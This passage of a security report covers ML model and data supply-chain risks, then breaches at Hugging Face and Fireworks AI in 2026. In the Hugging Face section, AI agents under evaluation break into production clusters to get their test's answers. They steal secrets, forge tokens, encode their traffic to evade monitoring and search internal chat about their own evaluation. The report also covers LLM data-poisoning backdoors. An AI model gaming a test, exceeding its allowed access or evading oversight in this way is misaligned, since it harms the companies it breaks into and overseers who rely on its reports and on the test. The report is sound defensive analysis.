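In one scenario, the attacker had no cloud credentials, only a stolen token for the company's source code system. They used it to change a file in a training project. When the training environment fetched and ran the new version, the attacker got a command line on a SageMaker machine. Hawkins notes that such machines often hold passwords for other systems, including data stores.

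The log entries are useful but ambiguous, because a data scientist who downloads a model to test it leaves much the same trace as a thief. An attacker who already knows where the files are can also skip the registry. One of the suggested searches for MLflow looks for the name of Hawkins's attack tool, which a careful attacker would change. Uploads are probably a better warning sign than downloads. Few accounts have a reason to overwrite a finished model, so an alert when any other account does so should produce few false alarms.

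On SageMaker and Azure, the searches for stolen or replaced models work only if the customer has turned on logging of access to the stored files. The notebook search doesn't need those logs. The MLflow searches use the MLflow server's own access log, which needs extra settings to record enough detail. Hawkins also recommends treating people who work on training systems as privileged users, like database administrators, and giving them separate accounts for that work. Deleting old models reduces the number an attacker could steal.

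### Formats that store only data

One remedy for pickle's risks is a format that contains no code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats that five widely used machine learning frameworks recommend. The table summarises part of that comparison and adds safetensors, which Unit 42 examined in January 2026.

| Format | What it stores | Can loading it run the author's code? |
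|---|---|---|
| Pickle and joblib | A complete model as Python objects | Yes, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and the calculations that use them | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive, in safe mode | Weights and a text description of the model | Safe mode should prevent it, but had flaws |
| Skops | A text description of a scikit-learn model | The user must approve unfamiliar parts, but the check had flaws |
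| ONNX | Weights and a limited set of predefined operations | Unlikely |
| PyTorch, weights only | Weights, in a restricted form of pickle | The restrictions should prevent it, but the user needs separate code for the model |
| Safetensors | Weights and a short text description | Not by itself, but the software that reads the description may run code |

Keras and Skops both present their formats as safer ways to load a complete model. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in the two, each of which let a malicious file run any code the attacker wanted. A Keras file could name an ordinary Python function where the library expected part of a model, and Keras would run it. After the developers restricted loading to trusted modules, the researchers got around the restriction by using one of Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for older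 files, so those needed no workaround. In Skops, the user could approve one name while the library used a different one.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many people don't install the updates promptly. After the first security fix came out, Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. Google's security team also told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code".

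Digregorio and colleagues conclude that security depends less on the file format than on what the loading software can be made to do. ONNX is safer because it allows only certain operations, but this restriction also means it does not support every model and is less suitable for further training.

When a file stores only a model's weights, the user must get the rest of the model from somewhere else. Unit 42 found flaws in three research libraries, one from NVIDIA, one from Salesforce and one from Apple and a Swiss university. Each library read a model's settings and passed them to a tool that could call any function named in them. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors, so the weights were harmless, but the settings stored with them could still start a program. All three libraries now restrict what the settings can call. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used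 these flaws. It also counted more than a hundred libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them use the same tool, though not necessarily in an unsafe way.

### Code that comes with the weights

Some models need their own Python code because their design is too new for the standard libraries. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is on five model-sharing sites. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories (1.74%) contained such code. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, and all 42 repositories on the two smallest sites contained it. The researchers identified most of these repositories by a label or certain file names, so the counts may include models that would load without the extra code.

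The share is small, but it includes prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. To load one of these models with Hugging Face's standard library, the user sets an option called "trust_remote_code", and the model's code then runs with the user's permissions. None of the five sites provides a comprehensive sandbox, an isolated environment that would limit what the code can reach.

Siddiq and colleagues examined the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. The analysis tool Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code and 32% of those on OpenCSG. About three quarters of Bandit's findings were a common kind of programming check that poses little risk, so these figures overstate the problem. A second tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories, most often for unsafe ways of loading data, including pickle.

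The researchers also searched for known malware patterns. Most matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D graphics format, and the search produced no clear evidence of malware. The study therefore measures how much unreviewed code people may run when they load models, but it provides only weak evidence of how much of that code is hostile.

### What scanners catch and miss

Of the sites in the two studies, only Hugging Face has documented automatic scanning for malicious models. It runs a general antivirus program, a pickle scanner and tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

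Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners with Hugging Face's permission. They uploaded undisguised, working attacks for their six flaws several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth got no final label because one scanner never finished. Both files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. A user could not tell from the label whether a scanner had checked the file and found nothing or had been unable to check it.

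The scanners also raised false alarms, labeling two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code. The pickle scanner depended on file names, so it caught a malicious pickle file under some names and missed it under others.

The test used too few files to give a reliable detection rate, but it shows that a public, undisguised attack could pass a scan with a reassuring label. Scanning is still worth doing, since both companies' tools caught the ordinary malicious pickle file.

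Siddiq and colleagues ran similar scanners on the repositories they had collected and found nothing in the code that runs during loading. The code may have been clean, but these scanners mainly inspect saved model files, not the Python code that comes with them, so they might have missed an attack there.

Labels can also make people less careful. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Forty-four worried that a Keras example could run arbitrary code with safe mode off, but only eight worried with it on. Nearly three quarters said that loading models from a site with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field.

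### What a signature can prove

A signature can show that a model has not changed since a particular person or organisation signed it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how this works in an open-source signing project. The software computes a hash for every file in the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes even slightly. It writes the hashes to a list, which the developer signs. Anyone who loads the model can compute the hashes again and compare them with the signed list.

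The project released version 1.0 of its software in April 2025, and it works with any model format (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 (NVIDIA, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*).

Neither Digregorio and colleagues nor Siddiq and colleagues tested signing, so the argument for it rests on its design. Signing could have exposed both the model that Unit 42 swapped during upload and the models that Hawkins overwrote in storage. The serving container would have to verify the insurer's claims model just before loading it. If the insurer verified the model only before uploading it, an attacker could still replace it afterwards.

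The signing key also has to be out of the intruder's reach. If the training job signs the models it produces, someone who takes over the job can sign a poisoned one.

Signing does not stop theft. A malicious author can validly sign a malicious model, so signing would have stopped the poisoned model in ModeLeak only if the victim had accepted models solely from approved signers. An organisation trying a model from an unknown author should assume that the model's code is hostile. It can run the model in a separate project with no other models or data, under an identity with as few rights as possible and without internet access.

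## Hugging Face, July 2026: an intrusion that began with a dataset

A platform has to run software to read an uploaded dataset, so a malicious dataset can give an outsider access to the platform's machines, much as a malicious model can. This happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which automatically processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the intruders were OpenAI agents under evaluation. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to obtain the solutions to their test.

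Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), was published on 16 July and described two ways of running code on a worker (a program that processes datasets). Its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, corrected this by explaining that the first method only read files.

Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and lost access on Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 actions on that Saturday. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Only 271 took place in the phases in which the agents moved through the company's internal systems.

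### Reading the worker's own files

A dataset on Hugging Face can include a configuration, a short text that specifies where the data are and how the platform should load them. A worker reads this configuration, then loads and converts the data.

The agents first tried to make the worker fetch "data" from network addresses, including the metadata service. Hugging Face allowed only approved addresses, and Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, notes that this check blocked the attempts.

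The agents then turned to HDF5, a format for scientific data in which one file can refer to raw data stored in another. Their dataset referred to files on the worker. When the worker loaded them, it returned its own source code and environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) lists AWS keys and a database password with no expiry date among those settings.

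No outside code had run at this point. The worker was a confused deputy, since it could read its own files and an outsider got it to do so on their behalf. The boundary between the uploader's configuration and the worker's file system failed because Hugging Face checked network addresses but not local paths. The loader could also read more than it needed, since converting a dataset requires that dataset's files but not the worker's passwords.

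### Running code on the worker

The second attack used a configuration field that should have contained a number. The agents instead entered a template, which is text with parts for software to fill in, and hid Python code inside it. When the loader evaluated the template, it ran the code.

In this intrusion, the boundary between data and code failed. cloudmagazin (2026) compares data pipelines with build systems, which companies use to build and test software. Companies know that build systems run code from many authors, so they give them dedicated machines, few permissions and limited network access. Data pipelines often run outside code too, but companies think of them as data processing and leave out these controls.

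Elastic recommends listing every program that reads untrusted datasets or models, and raising an alert if one of them unexpectedly opens a command line or starts a download tool. A conversion worker rarely needs to do either. The alert would not have caught the first attack, in which the worker only read files.

### From one worker to a whole cluster

Hugging Face ran the worker on Kubernetes, software that runs containers on a cluster of machines called nodes. The cluster's control plane starts containers and issues credentials to them.

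From the worker's container, the agents reached the metadata service of the underlying node and obtained the node's credentials. These had wider rights than the worker's, and the agents used them to identify themselves to the control plane as the node. The container should have been isolated from the node's identity, which a program that converts datasets does not need. Hugging Face has since blocked containers from reaching the metadata service. Delinea considers this the most effective single fix in the attack chain, although the agents would still have had the passwords from the worker's settings.

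A node can request tokens from the control plane for the software it runs. The agents requested tokens belonging to the storage driver, which connects containers to storage, and received some valid for 24 hours. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that the control plane issued these tokens through its documented procedure and the agents did not steal them.

The storage driver's role let it create containers anywhere in the cluster, far more access than it needed. Hugging Face also had no policy to reject containers with full access to their node. At 19:53 UTC on 11 July, the agents created such a container and took control of the node. They then spread across eleven nodes using containers that restarted themselves, so deleting the containers alone would not have removed the agents. Six minutes after taking the first node, they logged in to an internal database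 with the password from the worker's settings.

Over the next hour and a half, the agents read the secrets stored in the cluster. One production entry held 136 keys, and Hugging Face traced everything the agents did afterwards to their reading of that entry. Encrypting the stored secrets didn't protect them, because the agents had permission to read them. Storing the keys separately, with separate permissions, would have limited what the agents got from any one read, at least until they had administrator rights.

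### From one cluster to several

One of the 136 keys let devices join Hugging Face's private network. The company used it for automated software builds, and any device that joined with it could reach the internal build systems. The agents enrolled devices 181 times, mostly from a machine outside Hugging Face. The network accepted the key without checking where a device was.

Another key belonged to a connector that linked several clusters. The clusters were separate systems, but Hugging Face had used the same key for all of them. It had also given the key full administrator rights, which a connector does not need to pass on requests. The agents used the key at 22:43 and became administrators of two clusters within a second. They went on to reach most of the other clusters with the same arrangement.

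The secrets also included a private key for signing identity tokens. The agents could use it to make valid tokens without going through Hugging Face's issuing systems, so there was no record of those tokens being issued. Hugging Face saw the agents use the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets.

trackr.live recommends keeping such a key in a separate service that signs tokens but never releases the key. That would prevent theft of the key, but an intruder who controlled the software allowed to use the service could still request signatures. The service therefore also has to check whom each token is for and how long it will last. Replacing a stolen key may not work at once either, because other systems can go on accepting the old one until they update their stored list of trusted keys.

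Finally, the agents obtained a token that let them change a small number of internal code repositories. They opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to probe the build system. The token was too powerful for an unsupervised automated identity, but a separate policy on what the build system could run stopped the agents from going further.

### What the agents reached

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the damage, and Delinea and noze add details from the timeline.

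| System or data | What the agents did | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Read five datasets that appeared to contain the test's challenges and solutions | No tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications |
| Customer records | Read technical data about searches of datasets | No access to other customer records |
| Internal dataset database | Logged in and read data | No changes, and no sign of bulk copying in network logs |
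| Main production database | Tried to connect twice | No connection succeeded |
| Internal source code | Gained write access and opened a pull request | No unauthorised change reached released software |
| Published packages and container images | No known access | Files matched their expected fingerprints |

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the figure of "only five datasets" covers customer content and leaves out the credentials, clusters and code that the agents also reached. The logs show no bulk copying, but that does not rule out other data leaving, and some secrets clearly did. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation of public evidence from September 2026, adds that the agents searched the company's internal chat service, Slack, for information about their evaluation.

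Several controls worked. The node's role did not permit any of the changes the agents tried to make through the cloud provider's control plane. Adrien Carreira, an engineer who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive request was a simulation, which a cloud service can answer without carrying out. The agents therefore learned what they were not allowed to do, and a more destructive intruder with the same credentials would have met the same refusals. Other rules denied 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys. The main production database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses.

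None of these controls depended on anyone noticing the attack. The wide permissions that helped the agents would have helped a slower human intruder just as much. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches a similar view and recommends the usual remedies of narrow rights, short-lived credentials and monitoring of service identities.

### Why the response was slow

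Hugging Face's monitoring tools detected the attack in progress. Several produced warnings, and an AI system combined them into a coherent signal. But the system did not rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call engineers, and Hugging Face acknowledges that it lost valuable time as a result. It has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

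The intrusion was also hard to distinguish from normal activity. Most of the credentials were genuine, and the agents used them as their owners would. They sent instructions and results through public websites and through datasets on Hugging Face itself, so the traffic went to addresses with good reputations. They also encoded much of the traffic, so a first scan of what was captured found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to reverse the encoding.

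The location of the requests would have been a better clue. The agents sent them from two outside hosting companies, using credentials that the cloud had issued to a Hugging Face machine. A rule that accepted those credentials only from Hugging Face's own network would have blocked the requests. Google's new agent identities address the same problem.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

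In the clean-up, Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters with no sign of access by the agents, and rebuilt one core cluster from scratch. Delinea argues that this was necessary because a victim cannot prove that an intruder didn't use a long-lived, shared credential on a given system. Delinea has an interest in this argument because it sells products that issue short-lived credentials, but the scale of the clean-up supports the argument.

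### Poisoned data

The intruder at Hugging Face used a dataset to attack the machine that loaded it. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker alters training data so that a model learns something harmful, while the machines work normally. Repairing a data loader does not remove poisoned records, and a search for false records would probably have missed the Hugging Face dataset, which exploited the way the loader found and read data.

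An attacker may need only a few hundred records to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

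Teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple, and the number may differ for subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code only for certain users. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. But the researchers saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Fine-tuning is the kind of training that customers of a managed AI platform are most likely to do.

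A repair firm that regularly sends claims to the insurer could put an unusual phrase in a few hundred simple claims that the insurer is sure to approve quickly. A model trained on those claims might learn to associate the phrase with approval, and the firm could then add it to an inflated claim. The figure of 250 comes from language models and may not apply to a claims model, but the firm could try this without breaking into anything.

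An intruder with write access, such as the Viewer in XM Cyber's Ray test, could alter the stored data directly.

### What records of the data can detect

Provenance records show where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. If the insurer discovers that the repair firm's claims are suspect, it can use the records to find and remove them all, then retrain the model. But the records will not show that the claims are suspect, because they correctly name the firm as the source whether or not the firm is honest.

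Provenance can still help a customer choose which data to trust. A blogger at theguptalog (2026) claims to have published a dataset with a hidden backdoor on Hugging Face and left it there for six months before anyone noticed. The blogger later found three datasets with similar names, from accounts with no other activity. Nobody has verified the story, and the three datasets may be harmless, but customers have good reason to examine a dataset from an unknown account with no history before training on it. The blogger also could not see who had downloaded the poisoned data, and without those records a publisher that discovers a problem cannot warn the people affected.

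With versioning, an organisation keeps each state of a dataset, usually with a hash. The insurer can then compare this month's training claims with last month's and restore a clean copy. This would reveal edits to old claims. It would not help if the first version was already poisoned, and would help little with new claims, because a dataset that grows every day is expected to change. An intruder who can rewrite both the data and the stored hashes can hide an edit, so the hashes need separate protection.

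Access logs record which identity read or changed a file, and when. As with stored models, they are most useful when few identities should have write access to the data. An edit by an employee's account at three in the morning may stand out, but a hijacked training job's edits would appear under its usual identity. Investigators can also seldom tell from the logs whether a change was correct.

The three kinds of record work best together, but investigators need a reason to search them. If a test reveals strange behaviour in the insurer's model, for example, versioning can show when the relevant data changed, the logs can show which identity changed them, and provenance can show which other data came from the same source.

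### Government guidance on training data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three main risks to the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems: untrustworthy suppliers, deliberately altered data, and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually come to differ from its training data.

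The agencies advise organisations to use reliable sources and to record provenance in a signed, append-only log. Organisations should verify hashes when they store or move data, and whoever revises a trusted dataset should sign the new version. The agencies also recommend encryption, access controls based on data sensitivity, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. A model's output should generally have the same classification as its input, so the insurer would protect a summary of a medical claim as carefully as the claim itself.

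The agencies pay particular attention to large datasets collected from the web. Some of these are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put different content there. If the dataset's publisher supplies a hash of each original item, the user can detect the substitution. The agencies also recommend looking for anomalies and removing suspect data before training. This is the main defence they offer when the original source is malicious.

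These measures would have done little to stop the intrusion at Hugging Face. The malicious dataset was exactly what its uploaders had submitted, so its hash would have matched. The uploaders could also have signed it. A platform that accepts data from the public cannot restrict itself to trusted suppliers, so it has to assume that some datasets are written to exploit the loader, and isolate the jobs that read uploaded data.

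## Fireworks AI, October 2026: a provider's breach that reached its customers

The damage at Hugging Face stayed mostly inside the company. Three months later, someone broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, and much of the damage fell on its customers. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). At least three lost data: Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents; the ride-hailing company Uber; and Notion, which sells software for notes and shared documents. At Cursor, and apparently at Uber, the intruder took the data from cloud storage that the customer had given Fireworks access to.

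### Two break-ins in three weeks

Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job runs a model on test questions and scores the answers. It may need API keys, which are long passwords that programs send with their requests, to fetch the questions from the customer's database or to use another company's model for scoring. Customers had stored such keys and tokens with Fireworks as secrets, and the intruder could read them.

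If a customer had stored a key to its own database, Fireworks could warn the customer but could not replace the key.

The other break-in began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The next day, the intruder used that company to get into the machines and, in Fireworks's words, "run an unauthorized workload that led to additional customer data impact". According to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), Fireworks detected this the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said tens of thousands of files were involved. Some contained customer data.

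It is not clear why someone on a development machine could reach customer data. Fireworks has since moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection, which suggests that the separation between development machines and customer data had been too weak. It hired investigators from Unit 42, whose researchers had advised Vertex AI customers in 2024 to keep test environments separate from production.

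| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials and starts to contain it |
| 7 October | Someone uses compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and alerts Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 24 October | An intruder enters Fireworks's development machines through an outside cloud company |
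| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace delivers a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached some of its data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes an update, and Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber sends notices to drivers and state attorneys general |
| 13 November | Cursor explains that its own incident began at Fireworks |
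| 17 November | A former Uber driver sues Fireworks |

The intruder read Uber's data the day after Fireworks had started to contain the breach, so some compromised credentials still worked. Containment takes time, because a company has to work out which credentials an intruder holds before it can revoke them all. Uber could have closed the connection from its own side if it had known on 6 October, but it found out three days later.

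### How the stated scope grew

Fireworks published its first bulletin three days after the discovery and a fuller account a month after that.

| Type of data | What Fireworks reported on 9 October | What Fireworks reported on 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Access in a limited number of accounts | Access in a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing information | No sign of access | Access to invoices, balances and usage records |
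| Datasets | No evidence of access | Access in a limited set of accounts |
| Model weights | No evidence of access | Access to incomplete weights in a limited set of accounts |
| Prompts and answers from live requests | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

The intruder also reached the names, descriptions and creation dates of items that customers kept on the platform. A dataset's name can reveal a company's unannounced product. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers, so the intruder could not have taken them.

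Some of the growth could reflect the break-in of 24 October, which happened after Fireworks wrote its first bulletin. However, Claims Journal links the secrets, datasets and incomplete models to the investigation of the early-October breach. If that is right, an intruder may already have taken datasets when Fireworks reported no evidence of it. 杨 lists all the lost data together without assigning any of it to either break-in.

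Early in an investigation, "no evidence" often means only that the search is incomplete. A customer that relied on the first bulletin would have replaced its stored keys but would have had little reason to worry about its datasets for another month.

"Incomplete" weights could mean a model saved partway through training, which a thief may be able to run, or a few pieces of a larger file, which may be useless on their own. Fireworks's customers need to know which, because even a partly trained model may have memorised some of their data.

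Customers also had to correct their own accounts of the breach. On 29 October, Cursor named one tampered version of the extension and had no evidence that others were affected. Two weeks later, it named two. Fireworks first told Notion that the intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later, it said they might have reached real customer data. A customer in this position is safer assuming that the intruders have everything the provider could reach, including keys, and replacing all of those keys at once. This creates some unnecessary work, but waiting for a confirmed list gives the intruders more time.

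### Cursor: a read-only key that led to much more

An AI provider usually gives a customer a key so that the customer's software can call the provider's models. Sometimes the customer also gives the provider a key. For example, a customer that wants a provider to train a model on its data can leave the data in its own storage bucket and give the provider a key to read it. The customer still controls the bucket, but the provider has to keep the key safe.

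Cursor had issued Fireworks such a key, which gave access to a bucket of agent traces, step-by-step records of what Cursor's coding agents did for users. Cursor explains in *An update on our recent security incident* that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy data from the bucket. Most of the traces dated from 2025. They came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps Cursor from training on a user's work.

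The key was read-only, so the attacker could not alter the traces but could still use anything they contained. A coding agent's trace can include any password the agent came across in a file or command, and Cursor had failed to remove credentials from a small number of traces. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials in the exposed data.

Some of the credentials opened online business tools that Cursor itself used. Cursor has not explained how they got into the traces. One possibility is that its own employees use Cursor to write code, as one would expect, and left traces like everyone else. From these tools the attacker reached:

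- archived source code that was not in production use
- customer support records and emails
- usage figures and contact details
- summaries of some conversations with coding agents
- credentials that users had sent to the support team

The attacker used another stolen credential, this one from Cursor's internal data, to get write access to part of the extension marketplace, where users download add-ons for the editor. The marketplace caches extensions from Open VSX, a public collection, to speed up downloads. The attacker replaced cached copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an altered version. Neither Open VSX nor Anthropic distributed the altered version.

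IBM's testers had used much the same trick on SageMaker, overwriting a model's files without changing its registry entry. In both cases the catalogue still listed the genuine item. Cursor could probably have caught the swap by comparing each cached copy's fingerprint with the original's before delivering it.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the altered extension was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time on 29 October, and at most 5,000 users received it. It collected details such as the user's name, computer name and email address for code changes, and tried to set up a lasting remote connection to the attacker. The attempt to connect failed on most computers, partly because of mistakes in the attacker's code and partly because the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension still left a login key and background scripts behind. Uninstalling it might not remove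 them, so Cursor published a separate clean-up program.

The attacker did not reach Cursor's production systems or its official updates. Cursor releases its software from a separate code hosting system, which none of the credentials in this chain opened. Cursor also says the attacker did not get its release signing keys. Without this separation, a password left in an old trace might have led to a tampered version of the editor, which far more people would have installed.

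### Uber: valid credentials that set off no alarm

Uber's loss was simpler and affected more people. Someone used compromised credentials on 7 October to read images of drivers' licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber did not name the provider in its notice to drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), but the news site TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks.

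Early reports greatly understated the number of people affected. *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) gave a count of nearly 7,900 on 15 November, based on the state filings available by then. Two days later, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) gave a national total of 149,346, including 2,999 Iowa residents.

Uber had turned on alerts for the storage, but none went off. Uber said this was because Fireworks had validated the credentials and the data transfers were ones Fireworks permitted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), which describes a driver's complaint against Fireworks. An alert that checks only for invalid logins or forbidden transfers will not detect a thief using the vendor's credentials.

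Uber could instead have set an alert for unusual behaviour by a valid identity. A vendor that reads licences one at a time, as new drivers sign up, has little reason to read a hundred thousand in a day. But Uber has not published how quickly the intruder copied the files, what Fireworks's normal traffic looked like or where the requests came from. If Fireworks regularly read licences in large batches, such an alert might not have been triggered either.

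Accounts also differ on who controlled the storage. David describes it as a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, whereas the driver's complaint alleges that Fireworks was responsible for maintaining access and control. Uber's notice refers to its account with the provider. Who should have noticed the theft depends on who controlled the storage and on the contract between the two companies.

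The provider told Uber on 9 October that the credentials had been compromised. Uber cut its data connections and established four days later that the intruder had reached personal information. The notice to drivers is dated 10 November, four weeks later. Uber has found no misuse of the data and is offering affected people free credit monitoring. The delay is more serious for licence data than for keys, because a driver cannot replace a date of birth and can only watch for fraud, which nobody told these drivers to do until a month after the theft.

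### Limiting what a vendor's key can do

David advises companies to restrict each vendor's key to the data and networks it needs, send vendors as little data as possible, track where their secrets are, and practise cutting a vendor off. The cases at Cursor and Uber give some idea of how much each measure would have helped.

Cursor had already followed part of this advice, because its key could only read from one place. It has now also restricted, where possible, the network locations from which its service providers can use credentials. A similar rule would have blocked the outside requests at Hugging Face. Such rules help less against an intruder who is already inside the vendor's systems, because their requests may come from an approved address. The intruder at Fireworks was in this position on 24 October, with access to the company's development machines.

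Replacing the long-lived key with short-lived tokens has a similar limit, because an intruder who controls the vendor's service identity can keep requesting new tokens until someone notices.

Storing less data protects the customer wherever the thief is. Most of the traces that Cursor lost were at least nine months old. If Cursor had deleted them once Fireworks had finished with them, or searched them more thoroughly for passwords, the attacker might have found nothing that gave access to another system. Uber may likewise have needed each licence image only until it had verified the driver, although it has not explained why the images were still there. However, a company may want old traces to train its next model, and the law may require it to keep some identity records.

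All three companies cut Fireworks off quickly once they knew of a problem. Notion heard from Fireworks on the evening of 2 November and had disconnected its systems by the next morning. Doing this meant switching off a feature of its product. Cursor moved all its live requests to other providers, which is only possible for a company that has somewhere else to send them. (Cursor also replaced every credential in use on its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure, much as Hugging Face had done in July.)

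### Notion: chats that Fireworks was sorting

Notion used Fireworks to run models with freely available weights, which answered live requests from Notion's AI features. Fireworks also sorted past conversations into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use Notion's AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the intruders reached chat transcripts used for Insights, from under 1% of workspaces (a workspace is the shared area of one team or company).

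On 4 November, Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks, believing at the time that the intruders had seen only test data. The deletion could protect against further theft but could not retrieve files already copied. Notion depended on Fireworks to find out what had been taken, and received the final list of affected data only on 8 November. It contacted customers the next day.

Notion describes most of the transcripts as "unattributable", meaning they had no labels showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also did not include the results of tool calls, such as what the AI found when it searched a company's documents during a chat. Removing these details was a sensible precaution and probably reduced the harm a good deal.

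The text of a chat can still identify its author. An employee who asks for help with a letter may paste in the letter, with names and addresses. Notion tells affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they typed into a chat. Customers can review their transcripts inside Notion, so Notion evidently matched chats to workspaces. It may have compared them with its own records, which the intruders did not have.

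### What zero data retention covered

Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep prompts or model answers after handling a request. According to 杨, Fireworks applies this policy by default to its inference service, Nexus, and its Training SDK, a set of tools for training models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks found no impact on these products.

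This fits with the policy having worked, since an intruder who breaks into storage cannot take prompts that the provider never stored. But the policy does not hide a prompt while the model is processing it, so someone who controlled the machine running the model might be able to read each request as it arrived. Fireworks has found no evidence that this happened.

The policy did not cover jobs for which Fireworks had to keep files. In batch inference, a customer uploads a file of many prompts and collects the answers later, so the provider has to store both for a while. It also has to store uploaded training datasets, secrets used by evaluation jobs, unfinished model weights and invoices. Nearly everything Fireworks reported losing belongs to one of these groups. Notion's transcripts probably do too, because sorting past conversations is typical batch work, although Notion has not said how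 it sent them.

Fireworks also has an account-wide setting with the same name that works differently. EconoTimes' *Fireworks' Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports chief executive Lin Qiao's explanation of it. The setting is off by default. When a customer turns it on, Fireworks blocks batch jobs and uploads that need storage but leaves earlier batch files in place. Customers have to delete those files themselves, and Fireworks says it keeps no copies once they do.

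Suppose the insurer uses a model on Fireworks to summarise claims. Fireworks does not keep the text of claims that the insurer's software sends one at a time, but it stores the whole file if an employee uploads last year's claims to run overnight. Turning on the account-wide setting the next morning would not remove that file. An employee who knew only that the company had bought a service with "zero data retention" could easily miss the difference.

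No retention policy at Fireworks could have protected Cursor's traces either, because Cursor owned the bucket they were in. The same is true of Uber's licences if Uber owned the storage. A customer therefore needs to ask what data a provider can access as well as what data it keeps.

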